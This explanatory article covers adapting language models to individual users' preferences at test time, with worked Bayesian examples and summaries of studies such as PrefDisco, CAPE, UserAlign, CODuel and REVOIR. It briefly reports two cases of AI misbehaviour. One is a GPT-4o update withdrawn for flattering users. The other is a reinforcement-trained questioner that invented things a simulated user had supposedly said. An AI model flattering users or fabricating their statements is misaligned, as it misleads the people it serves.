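# Adapting a language model to an individual user's preferences in context and at test time

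## What it means to adapt a language model to one user without retraining it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with probabilities that depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A company usually trains one set of weights and uses it for everyone. Adapting the model to an individual means making its answers fit what that person wants. In *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this the missing piece of current practice. Further training can adapt the model by changing its weights for each user. Test-time adaptation happens while the model runs, without updating the weights for that user. It is called in-context adaptation when it works only through text in the prompt, such as instructions, examples or past conversation.

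A person using a chat assistant for the first time asks, "How does compound interest work?" She wants a brief answer with a worked example, such as 1,000 invested at 5 per cent growing to 1,157.63 after three years. She does not say so, and the assistant replies with six paragraphs under headings. Another person could ask the same question and be happy with that reply. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a similar example, in which some people want a concise definition and others want a detailed explanation with examples, and argues that neither group is wrong about quality. The new user does not fit exactly into either group, because she wants a brief answer that includes an example.

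In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) write the quantity to maximise as r(x, y, u), because the quality of a response y depends on the user u as well as the prompt x. A question on its own supplies x but no information about u, so any rule that picks a response from x alone must treat everyone who asks the same question alike.

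### Where the default answer comes from

The six paragraphs are largely a product of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining on large amounts of text. (The model before post-training is the base model.) In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, annotators see two responses to one prompt and choose between them. A reward model then learns to give each response a number that makes those choices likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common construction, a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores to choices:

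P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 1.39 gives 0.8.

The formula does not record who made each choice. If 60 of 100 annotators firmly prefer the long explanation of compound interest and 40 firmly prefer the brief one, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(60/40), about 0.41, in favour of the long one. The gap would be the same if all 100 wavered and each chose the long one six times in ten. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context". They prove that, with many responses to compare, the fitted scores rank them by Borda count, the average probability that a response wins against each of the others. This ranking ignores how strongly each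 annotator prefers one response to another. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them prefer other responses to information on grants for low-income students, so training makes that information rarer, with a small gain to the majority and a large loss to the few who need it.

RLHF next trains the language model to score highly on the reward while penalising distance from where it started. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal result of this training has a simple form:

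new probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × exp(β × r(y))

The reference probability comes from the model before reweighting, and dividing by the sum over all responses makes the new values add up to 1. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly reward outweighs closeness to the reference model. (Korbak and his co-authors divide the reward by β, so a large β in their paper is a small one here.)

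If a model starts out equally likely to write either answer, this formula with β = 1 makes it write the long answer 60 per cent of the time, matching the 60–40 split among annotators. At β = 10 the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the model writes the long answer 98 per cent of the time, even though only 60 per cent of annotators preferred it.

Such splits are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two preference datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39 per cent of pairs in one and 24 per cent in the other. Verbosity contributed to 38 and 44 per cent of the disagreements they classified by hand, and an underspecified prompt to 20 and 22 per cent. Reward models trained on these data scored the two responses in a split pair about as far apart as those in an agreed pair, even when trained on every vote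 instead of the majority's. Actual reward models can therefore favour one side more strongly than the 60–40 arithmetic suggests.

After OpenAI withdrew a GPT‑4o update because it flattered users, the company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference".

### What the system can know, and where it can use it

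The system can get information about the new user in three ways. She can state what she wants, either once in the conversation or in a standing setting such as ChatGPT's custom instructions. She can also reveal her preferences through examples or choices, such as picking one of two answers, which produces a preference pair. Finally, the system can keep a memory of earlier conversations, such as one where she asked for a shorter answer. It can store this memory as raw text or as a user profile, which is a summary of facts about her. At cold start, the system has none of this information.

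The system can put any data it has about the user into the prompt. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, in which a function extracts the relevant part of the user's data and joins it to her question, and the model answers the combination. Problems arise in the extraction because a summary loses detail, a search through old conversations can return irrelevant ones, and the prompt has a maximum length.

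The other place is the decoding step, where the system turns the model's probabilities into text. Guided decoding uses a reward or classifier to change those probabilities or to choose among finished responses. The reweighting formula applies here too, with her reward in place of the pooled one. Suppose the deployed model gives probability 0.70 to a long answer, 0.25 to a brief answer without an example, and 0.05 to a brief answer with a worked example, and her rewards for them are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the probabilities become 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. At β = 3 they become 0.03, 0.19 and 0.78. Because the formula multiplies the model's original probabilities, a response with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

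A simple way to approximate this is to sample N responses, score each for this user and return the best. With the probabilities above, eight samples have only a 34 per cent chance of including at least one brief answer with an example, and 32 samples have an 81 per cent chance. If the scorer is a large language model, having to read all N responses becomes a bottleneck. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) starts from this procedure and tries to remove that bottleneck.

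Korbak and his co-authors point out that fine-tuning and decoding are two ways to approach the same target distribution. Choosing that target is a separate problem from reaching it. A system may infer the user's preferences incorrectly, or infer them correctly and still write six paragraphs when the user wants a short answer.

### Training a copy for each user instead

Per-user fine-tuning stores information about each user in weights, usually in an adapter, commonly LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) count 4.19 million trained weights per user in the configuration they tested and project 8.60 GB of storage for 1,024 users. At that rate, a million users need more than 8 terabytes. A written profile takes a few kilobytes per user, but the model must process it again at every request.

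Sui and colleagues compared private adapters with retrieval, which places a user's past records in the prompt, on six tasks from LaMP, a benchmark built on individual users' histories. The adapters did better on five tasks, including film tagging, where their accuracy was 0.619 against 0.552 for retrieval. On one of the other four, the margin was within the noise. Retrieval did better at sorting news articles, 0.817 to 0.801. Both methods started from a copy of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, that had already been trained for the task, so we can infer little from the comparison about what a current model can do with a good prompt. But the results are evidence against the idea that prompting always matches training when a user has a long history.

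She has no history, however. With a single past record, the private adapter scored 0.793 on the news task, compared with 0.783 for the same model without personalisation. Liu and colleagues warn that adapters can overfit when a user's data are sparse or noisy, and that a new version of the underlying model may force the provider to retrain every adapter. A plain-text profile can be copied to the new model. The same survey credits adapters with a privacy advantage, since a user's own module need not pass through a shared one. Gârbacea adds that prompts can steer surface behaviour but struggle to change how a model reasons, and expects hybrids to work best, with prompts handling the immediate context and training handling stable, long-term preferences. Her position paper offers no experiment to support this judgement, but it fits the film-tagging result.

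The distinction between the approaches is also becoming less clear. Sui and colleagues' method, LINEUP, learns shared components once from many users and then fits only eight numbers per person, which take up 16 bytes. This is still per-user training because it runs an optimiser for each user, though it needs very few resources.

Access to fine-tuning is narrowing too. OpenAI told developers on May 7, 2026 that organisations which had never used its self-serve fine-tuning could no longer start, and its *Deprecations* page says existing customers can't create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Anyone who can send a request can still write a prompt, or ask for several responses and choose one. Decoding methods that adjust each token need the model's token probabilities, which a commercial service may not expose.

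### What a few choices reveal

Suppose the assistant now offers the new user a brief and a detailed answer to each of three questions, and she picks one each time. The two hypotheses are that she prefers brief answers and that she prefers detailed ones, each with probability 0.5 before she chooses. Under either hypothesis, she picks the kind of answer she prefers with probability 0.8, which corresponds to the gap of 1.39 in the Bradley–Terry formula. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of her choices under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

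If she picks the brief answer three times:

prefers brief: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256  
prefers detailed: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004  
P(prefers brief) = 0.256 / 0.260 ≈ 0.985

If she picks it twice and the detailed one once:

prefers brief: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064  
prefers detailed: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016  
P(prefers brief) = 0.064 / 0.080 = 0.8

Each brief choice multiplies the odds that she prefers brief answers by four, and each detailed choice divides them by four, so two brief choices out of three give the same odds as a single brief choice. The figure of 0.985 is the probability that she prefers brief answers, not the probability that she will pick one next time. On these assumptions, even a person who prefers brief answers picks them only 80 per cent of the time, so the probability that her fourth choice will be brief is 0.79.

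Multiplying the probabilities assumes that her choices are independent given her preference. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) state the same assumption for their version of this update in *Agentic-Priors*. If she made all three choices in one hurried minute, the hurry would affect all of them, and 0.985 would be too high. The calculation also treats her preference as fixed, but one person's preferences can differ between prompts or topics, a finding that the decoding method *EXACT* (2026) builds on. For example, she may want a short answer about interest rates but every detail about a diagnosis.

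The prior matters most when there is little data, and before the first choice it is all there is. If only one user in five preferred brief answers, three brief choices would give a probability of 0.94 that this user does, and two out of three would give 0.5. Arcanjo and colleagues had a language model supply the prior, for example by estimating what a traveller would pay to save an hour. Across seven datasets, this raised accuracy before the first observed choice by 5 to 40 percentage points over an uninformed prior. On most of them, describing only the task did almost as well as also describing the person. The datasets covered choices among trips, cars, beers and financial products, so the size of the gain may not carry over to styles of answer. They also put past choices in the prompt and had the model predict the next one directly, which was never significantly better than the explicit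 update and at worst 18 points less accurate.

The three choices give no evidence about whether she wants the worked example, because neither hypothesis covers it. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) handles such gaps with a hidden variable, roughly a type of user, that links preferences across a population, so an answer about length also changes the estimate for examples. This helps if she resembles other users who like brevity. But if most of them find examples tedious and she wants one, the estimate becomes less accurate, and asking her directly would work better.

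*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), like Korbak and his co-authors, interprets the reweighting formula itself as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(β × reward) as the evidence. This update is about which response to write, unlike the one above, which is about what the user is like. The two are connected when the estimate of her preferences sets the weights in the reward.

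To adapt to a new user, the system first asks the user a few carefully chosen questions, infers what it can from their examples and choices, and stores the result for later conversations. If the prompt does not change the model's behavior enough, a reward fitted to the user's preferences can guide decoding. Before each answer, the system must determine whether the stored information is relevant to the question. Developers can establish that adaptation has helped the user only by comparing the results with those of the unadapted model.

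## Asking a new user the right questions

A new user asks how compound interest works, and the assistant has no record of her. It can ask how she would like it explained, write two explanations and let her pick one, or give the answer that suits most people and see whether she objects.

If a new user wants short answers with a worked example, an open question could bring out both wishes at once. But she would have to put them into words, and Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, point out that this can be demanding, and the result imprecise, when tastes are complex. Picking between two answers only requires her to recognise what she likes, but she has to read both, and her choice gives no evidence about any feature they share. A generic answer turns out to be hard to beat, and it takes no effort from her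 unless it is wrong.

### How much a question can reveal

Expected information gain is the usual measure for comparing questions. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits it to Lindley, who proposed it in 1956. It is the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty on average, calculated before the user has given the answer. Entropy measures the uncertainty. For two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p it is

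H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Even odds give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, use a convenient form of the gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, if the system already knew her preference)

The first term is the system's uncertainty about her reply. The second removes the part of that uncertainty that comes from noise in her choices, since the system can't learn anything about her from noise.

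As before, the user is equally likely to prefer brief or detailed answers, and her choices match her preference 80 per cent of the time. She is therefore equally likely to choose either answer, so the first term is 1 bit. The second is H(0.8), or about 0.72 bits, so showing her a brief and a detailed answer yields about 0.28 bits. The assistant could instead ask whether she works in an office. If 55 per cent of people who prefer brief answers do, compared with 45 per cent of people who prefer detailed ones, that question yields about 0.007 bits, nearly forty times less.

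The gain also depends on the system's current estimate of the user's preferences. Once she has picked three brief answers in a row, a fourth question about length would yield only 0.018 bits. If her choices about worked examples are equally reliable, a question about those would yield 0.28 bits, as much as the first question about length, because the odds are still even. The assistant should therefore ask about worked examples next.

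A user's choice between two answers gives at most 1 bit of information about their preferences. A model might need to learn whether a user wants brief or detailed answers, and whether they want an example. If the four combinations are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 2 bits, so the user would have to make two choices even if they never misjudged a pair. One full reply to an open question could settle both points.

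*BED-LLM* (2025) applies this kind of calculation at deployment, using an existing language model. It can be used to learn a user's preferences, among other things. The calculation needs a list of hypotheses and the probability of each answer under each hypothesis. A question about worked examples won't seem worth asking unless at least one hypothesis involves them.

### What happens when a model is simply told to ask

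A developer can skip the calculation and instruct the model to find out what the user wants before answering. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic this way. The problems came from ten existing benchmarks, including contest mathematics, medical exam questions and social reasoning, where a problem has a right answer but people may want it explained differently. Language models wrote 100 personas, each with a background, a personality and areas of expertise. For each persona and problem, a model chose which of 20 to 25 attributes of an answer mattered, such as jargon, analogies or reassurance, and gave each chosen attribute a preferred level and a weight. Three human annotators checked the choice of attributes in 20 scenarios and agreed with one another only moderately.

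Each benchmark has 1,000 scenarios. In each, a simulated user answers the model's questions truthfully but volunteers nothing, and the conversation lasts at most five turns. A judge model then grades the final answer on each relevant attribute, and the alignment score is the weighted sum of the grades. Every model also answers twice more, once with no information about the user (the generic answer) and once with the full profile in its prompt. The scores of these two answers set the 0 and 100 points of a normalized scale. If the generic answer scored 2.9, the answer after questioning 2.5, and the answer written from the full profile 4.5, the normalized score would be 100 × (2.5 − 2.9) / (4.5 − 2.9) = −25.

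Of the 210 combinations of model and task, 61 had negative scores, or 29.0 per cent, a figure later work often repeats. Each score is an average over many scenarios, so this is not the share of individual conversations that went wrong. Six of the 61 scores are within one point of zero and could be noise. The lowest was −50, for o3 on logic puzzles. The positive scores were modest, and even the highest, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on contest mathematics, closed 40 per cent of the gap to the full profile.

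The models asked too few questions, averaging fewer than 1.5 with five turns available. Alignment was better where models asked more (a correlation of 0.445), and Li and colleagues argue that asking one or two questions led models to change parts of an answer that had been fine before. But when the experimenters forced the models to ask two, four or eight questions, alignment rose on social and commonsense problems and fell on mathematics and science.

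Accuracy also fell, from 65.2 per cent with no personalisation to 61.8 per cent when the model received the full profile and 60.1 per cent when it had to ask. Having to meet the user's preferences while solving the problem therefore accounted for most of the loss, even without any questioning. Li and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning on mathematics makes models rely on a few practised routes to a solution, which fail when a user needs a different one. They didn't test this by comparing a model before and after such training, and the results don't consistently support it. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, beat its own generic answers on all ten tasks, while o3, from the same generation, did worse than its own on five. All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results identify a failure to check for in current models but don't measure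 how large it is now.

### What earlier users can tell the system

The same group's follow-up, *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, uses PrefDisco's simulated users, but its system, CAPE, chooses the questions instead of leaving that to the language model. CAPE learns which preferences go together from the complete profiles of earlier users. For a new user, it picks five of 15 criteria to ask about, one at a time, either by information gain or by choosing the criterion with the most uncertain preference. In one example, it asks whether the user wants a conversational tone, then asks about humour if the user strongly wants one or formal definitions if the user strongly does not.

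On four of PrefDisco's tasks, CAPE closed 77 to 87 per cent of the gap between the generic answer and the full-profile answer. A small model (Llama-3.1-8B) prompted to ask questions closed 18 to 31 per cent. After reinforcement learning that rewarded it for the final alignment, the same model closed 55 to 76 per cent. On the mathematics problems, however, it had learned to ask everyone the same questions. In a variant with a more talkative simulated user, the trained model invented things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulator responded as if these were true.

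A baseline that asks no questions and writes every answer to the average preferences of earlier users scored 72 to 82 per cent, beating the reinforcement-trained questioner on three of four tasks. Asking five well-chosen questions added only four to six points. The baseline still requires data on earlier users' preferences, unlike the generic answer, which scores zero on this scale by definition. Because language models wrote the personas, the personas' preferences may follow more predictable patterns than those of real people, which would inflate the scores of both the baseline and CAPE.

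A new provider has no earlier users whose preferences it can average. Arcanjo and colleagues instead have a language model state a prior about the new user. This prior predicted choices about as well as a statistical model fitted to roughly 6 to 40 surveyed users, so it is useful for the first few dozen people, after which the provider should use real data.

### Picking the best answer from a fixed pool

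CAPE needs a list of criteria that users can rate. If the assistant has no such list, it can have users compare finished answers. UserAlign, by Pădurean and colleagues, does this using best-arm identification, the problem of finding the best of several slot machine arms in as few pulls as possible. In UserAlign, each arm is a candidate answer and each pull is one comparison by the user.

The system first writes a pool of 20 texts (or 40 images). Half are ordinary samples, and for the other half the model lists different interests people might bring to the question and writes one answer for each. An embedding model turns every text into a list of 64 numbers. The system represents the user's taste as 64 weights, so that multiplying and adding gives each answer a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula links the scores to her choices. UserAlign then repeats four steps:

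1. It finds the weights that best fit her choices so far, along with the set of all weights that remain plausible.
2. It takes the answer with the highest score under the best-fitting weights as the current favourite.
3. It looks for the challenger that could beat this favourite by the widest margin under any plausible weights.
4. If that margin is below a threshold, it stops and returns the favourite. Otherwise it asks her to compare the two.

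One version of the method allows for noisy choices and is proven to return, with high probability, an answer close to the best in the pool. In practice it needs too many comparisons. The version that Pădurean and colleagues recommend treats every choice as free of error, so each comparison removes all the weights that are inconsistent with the user's choice. If no weights remain, the system falls back on the best fit. Assuming error-free choices is a strong assumption, because a user who picks what she prefers 80 per cent of the time has only an 11 per cent chance of making ten comparisons without a mistake. The argument for it is that people usually know what they want during a short session on a single task.

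Unlike most work on this problem, UserAlign includes a test with real people. Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 participants online. Half chose according to their own tastes, and the other half played a persona. At the end, each participant compared the selected answer with the model's default answer, without knowing which method produced each. The table gives the share of participants following their own tastes who preferred the selected answer.

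| How the system selected the answer | Food, 5 comparisons | Food, 10 comparisons | Images, 10 comparisons | Images, 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the user | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| From random comparisons | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| From UserAlign's comparisons | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |

UserAlign had higher win rates when participants played a persona, up to 89.2 per cent for food and 90.0 per cent for images. The standard errors are between three and four points, so its advantage over random comparisons is suggestive for food and indistinguishable from noise for images. In this study, going from no comparisons to five random ones raised win rates far more than choosing the comparisons carefully did.

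Ten comparisons are a lot for a single question, since few people would read twenty explanations of compound interest to get a good one. The sessions took seven and a half minutes on average, and UserAlign starts over with each new question.

### Spreading the comparisons over a session and over users

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) uses a setting closer to how a tutor would work. Each student asks 24 questions in one session. For every question, the system picks two of six teaching styles (formal proof, worked examples, guiding questions, analogies, a short summary sheet or slow step-by-step coaching), shows an answer in each, and records which one the student chooses. It applies what it learns from these choices to the student's later questions and to later students. By contrast, UserAlign and T-POP, which steers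 decoding with a reward learned from comparisons, learn each user's preferences from scratch.

The student has to read both answers, so the benchmark, TutorDuel, charges the system for both. With U for how much the student likes an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, the regret for one question is

regret = 2 × U(best) − U(first shown) − U(second shown)

If a user's three favourite styles are worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 to her, showing her the first and third gives a regret of 0.7. Showing the first and second gives 0.2, the lowest possible regret because the system must show two different styles. Puech and colleagues subtract this minimum and call the remainder excess regret. They score a method by the share of excess regret it removes compared with showing random pairs.

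The paper's method, CODuel, describes a student by seven weights. Six measure how much she generally likes each style, and the seventh measures how closely her choices follow a separate model's rating of which style suits the question. After each session, CODuel refits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the weights of all past students. Each component describes a common pattern of taste, except for one broad component kept for students unlike any so far. This mixture is the prior for the next student. Each choice she makes updates the estimates within every component and shifts probability towards the components that predicted it well. CODuel picks the pair that minimizes the immediate expected regret plus the expected regret over the rest of the session after her choice is known, so it can accept a slightly worse pair that gives more information about her preferences.

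Data from earlier students can also mislead the system when the next student has little in common with them. CODuel therefore uses the shared prior only after at least eight sessions, and only while that prior predicts past students' choices better than a learner that starts afresh with each student. In a simulated population of students with nothing in common, CODuel's excess regret was 13 per cent higher than the separate learner's without this check and equal to it with the check.

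Puech and colleagues tested CODuel on topics and students they had not used to design it. Each score below is the percentage reduction in excess regret compared with random pairs.

| Method | Eight new profiles | 350 students with mixed traits | The same, with personal quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best competing method | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel's learner with no information from other students | 30 | 27 | 28 |
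| Best single pair for each student, chosen in hindsight | 76 | 66 | 68 |
| Best seven weights for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

CODuel's advantage over the separate learner grew as more students arrived. Its excess regret was 14 to 16 per cent lower over the first quarter of arrivals and 27 to 31 per cent lower over the last quarter. Looking ahead when choosing pairs improved the result by only half a per cent, which was not statistically significant, and a single bell curve did as well as the mixture. It did help to know how widely students differ around their average, since a prior that assumed everyone was nearly the same raised excess regret by 9 to 30 per cent.

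All these students are simulated. A language model, gpt-6-luna, read a written profile of each student and chose between answers as that student would. The utilities that define regret come from the same model's choices. Two of the authors also made 204 of the choices. The model agreed with one of them 74 per cent of the time and with the other 73 per cent, while the two agreed with each other 70 per cent of the time. The simulation is therefore about as good as an outsider's guess at what a described student would like, but it is not evidence of what real students would choose. The benchmark also doesn't measure learning, and Puech and colleagues note that the style a student prefers may not be the one that teaches her best.

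### Training a model to ask as a Bayesian would

CAPE and CODuel estimate the user's preferences with a small statistical model outside the language model. Li, Chang and Garcia instead trained a language model to do the questioning. They trained it once for all users, and its weights stay fixed when a new user arrives.

In Li, Chang and Garcia's film task, a simulated user has hidden weights on eight film attributes. The system may ask ten times which of two familiar films the user prefers, and must then recommend one of 40 unseen films. The teacher is a program that keeps an approximate probability distribution over the weights, updates it after every answer, and always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. They recorded the teacher on thousands of synthetic users and trained Llama-3.1-8B, the student, to reproduce the recordings. They trained one version of the student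 only on the teacher's questions and final recommendation, and another to also write out the teacher's current estimate of the weights before each question and a score for every candidate film before recommending one.

The untrained model recommended the user's best film 3 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The version trained on questions alone did so 8.5 per cent of the time, the version that wrote out its estimates 34.5 per cent, and the teacher 41 per cent. The questions-only version had collected much of the information it needed, because a Bayesian calculation run on its transcripts recovered much of the teacher's success rate. But it usually failed to turn ten answers into the right recommendation without the intermediate steps. The choice of questions also mattered, since models trained on a teacher that chose questions at random found the best film 17 percentage points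 less often.

A model can therefore ask a new user sensible questions, receive clear replies, and still fail to combine them. Writing down an explicit estimate is a simple remedy. However, Li, Chang and Garcia also used two puzzle tasks, and a model trained on any two of the three tasks did no better on the third than the untrained model. A model that asks about styles of explanation would need its own teacher, with its own hypotheses and account of how people answer. The users in the study also answered without error, and each result rests on a single training run.

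### When to stop asking

Information gain ranks questions but does not determine when another question is no longer worth the user's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the value of information, which is how much the user's reply is expected to improve the final answer. The assistant asks only if this improvement outweighs the time and effort of reading the question and replying.

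Suppose an answer of the right length is worth 1 to the new user and one of the wrong length is worth 0. If she is equally likely to want a brief or a detailed answer, answering at once is worth 0.5 on average. One comparison raises the chance of getting the length right to 0.8, a gain of 0.3. If she picks the brief answer, a second comparison would yield another 0.18 bits of information but would be worth nothing by itself. If she picks the brief answer again, the assistant will write a brief answer, as it would have anyway. If she picks the detailed one, the odds return to even and either length is as good as the other. A system that asks until it is certain enough would still ask for the second comparison.

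REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, estimates these quantities with a language model. It lists several things the user might mean, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, simulates the user's reply to each candidate question, and scores the best answer it could then give. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the model, versions that used information gain or a certainty threshold were nearly as correct as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. On household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many. Simulated users supplied the replies in both tests.

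Even with its reasoning effort set above "low", GPT-5.4-mini without REVOIR asked very few questions, and its answers did not improve consistently. PrefDisco recorded the same shortage of questions in older models.

REVOIR considers only one question ahead, so it stops too early in the compound-interest example, where a second question helps only if a third can follow. After her first choice, the assistant could plan to ask a second time, and a third time only if the second choice contradicts the first. This plan raises the chance of the right length from 0.8 to 0.896 and takes 1.32 further questions on average, so it is worthwhile whenever the burden of a question to her is below about 0.07. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) addresses the need to plan beyond the next question by training assistants on questions whose answers make later questions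 useful, within the effort that users choose to make.

The burden of a question also depends on the situation. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent with several tasks that all depend on one person. Each question takes some of that person's attention, which another task may need, though the agent can do other work while it waits for a reply.

Sometimes the user will correct a bad answer without being asked. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users do so, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges overall, while the other methods they compared on a smaller model needed more. If a guess is right half the time, only half of users have to correct it, whereas every user would have to answer a question. So if a correction is as informative as a reply, guessing first burdens users less on average unless a correction is more than twice the burden of answering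 a question. An assistant asked to explain compound interest should usually just answer, since the new user can reject the explanation by saying "shorter", but a kitchen robot should ask before pouring milk for someone who may avoid dairy.

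## Inferring preferences from a few examples in the prompt

The new user has now compared a few pairs of answers. The simplest way to use her choices is to copy the pairs into the prompt, mark the answer she chose in each, and have the language model answer her next question based on them. This doesn't require a list of criteria or a survey of earlier users. But the model has to infer the pattern in her choices, and a few choices may fit several patterns.

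### What a handful of choices can carry

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user's N preference pairs as an N-bit representation of that user. Each pair records a choice between two answers, so a system that sees nothing else can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user. Eight pairs can distinguish at most 256, and telling apart all 1,500 simulated users in the paper's largest test would take at least eleven.

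Noise in the user's choices lowers this limit. A user who picks the answer she prefers 80 per cent of the time gives at most 0.28 bits per choice, as calculated earlier. Eight such choices give at most 2.2 bits, about enough to identify one of four or five equally likely kinds of user. Overlap between the pairs also lowers the limit. If every pair contrasts a brief answer with a detailed one, the choices can only show which of the two she prefers, which is 1 bit of information however many pairs she sees.

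A prompt with three of her choices could look like this, with the full text of each answer in place of the descriptions:

> This user compared two answers to each of three questions. The first question was "What is inflation?" Answer A had two sentences and the example of a loaf of bread that goes from 2.00 to 2.10. Answer B had five paragraphs on causes and measurement. The user chose A. The second question was "How do bonds work?" Answer A had six paragraphs on issuers, maturity and risk. Answer B had two sentences and the example of a bond of 1,000 that pays 40 a year. The user chose B. The third question was "What is a pension?" Answer A had two sentences. Answer B had two sentences and the example of a saver who pays in 200 a month for 30 years, 72,000 in all. The user chose B. Write the answer this user would prefer to the question "How does a mortgage work?"

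The user wants brief answers with a worked example. Her three choices fit that preference, but they also fit others, because in the first two pairs the brief answer is also the one with the example. Suppose that, before seeing her choices, we think it equally likely that she cares only about brevity, only about examples, or about both. Suppose also that each feature she cares about adds 1.39 to an answer's reward. She then picks an answer that has one more of these features than the alternative 80 per cent of the time, and one that has two more 94.1 per cent of the time.

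only brevity: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.320  
only examples: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512  
both: 0.941 × 0.941 × 0.8 = 0.708

Dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.33 and 0.46. After three choices that all fit her real preference, the probability that she does not care about length is still 0.33. In a fourth pair, both answers could include an example and differ only in length. If she picks the shorter one, the probability that she cares about length rises from 0.67 to 0.76.

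### A test with a known right answer

To check whether language models draw such conclusions correctly, researchers need a task where they can calculate the correct one. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses flight booking, a setting taken from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried, Klein and Dragan, 2022). In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose.

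Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all scaled from 0 to 1. Each simulated user has four hidden weights, one per feature, taken from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A negative weight means the user prefers low values. This gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 users, excluding the one who is indifferent to every feature. A flight's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the user's weight for it, and the user always chooses the flight with the highest reward.

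For example, a user could have a weight of −1 on price, −0.5 on duration and 0 on the rest:

| Flight | Price | Duration | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.65 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.60 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.95 |

A user may choose flight B even though flight A is the cheapest, but *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that untrained language models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option.

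The ideal assistant starts with all 624 sets of weights equally likely. When the user chooses flight B, it discards every set under which A or C would have been the best choice, including the set that counts only price. It then averages the remaining sets, which stay equally likely, and recommends the flight with the highest reward under the average. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested every assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, without telling the assistants whether they were right.

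Even the ideal assistant cannot identify every user, because five choices among three flights can form only 3⁵ = 243 patterns, and 544 of the 624 sets of weights rank flights differently. (Each of the other 80 is another set doubled, so it gives the same ranking.) The table shows how often each assistant recommended the flight the user would take. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

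| Assistant | After one choice | After five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People acting as the assistant (48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |
| Ideal assistant | 58% | 81% |

The three smallest models did little better than guessing and improved very little with four more choices. Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, while the ideal assistant gained 23. Accuracy improved with size within each model family, but all of these models predate those trained to reason at length before answering, so the results don't show how well current models infer preferences from a few examples.

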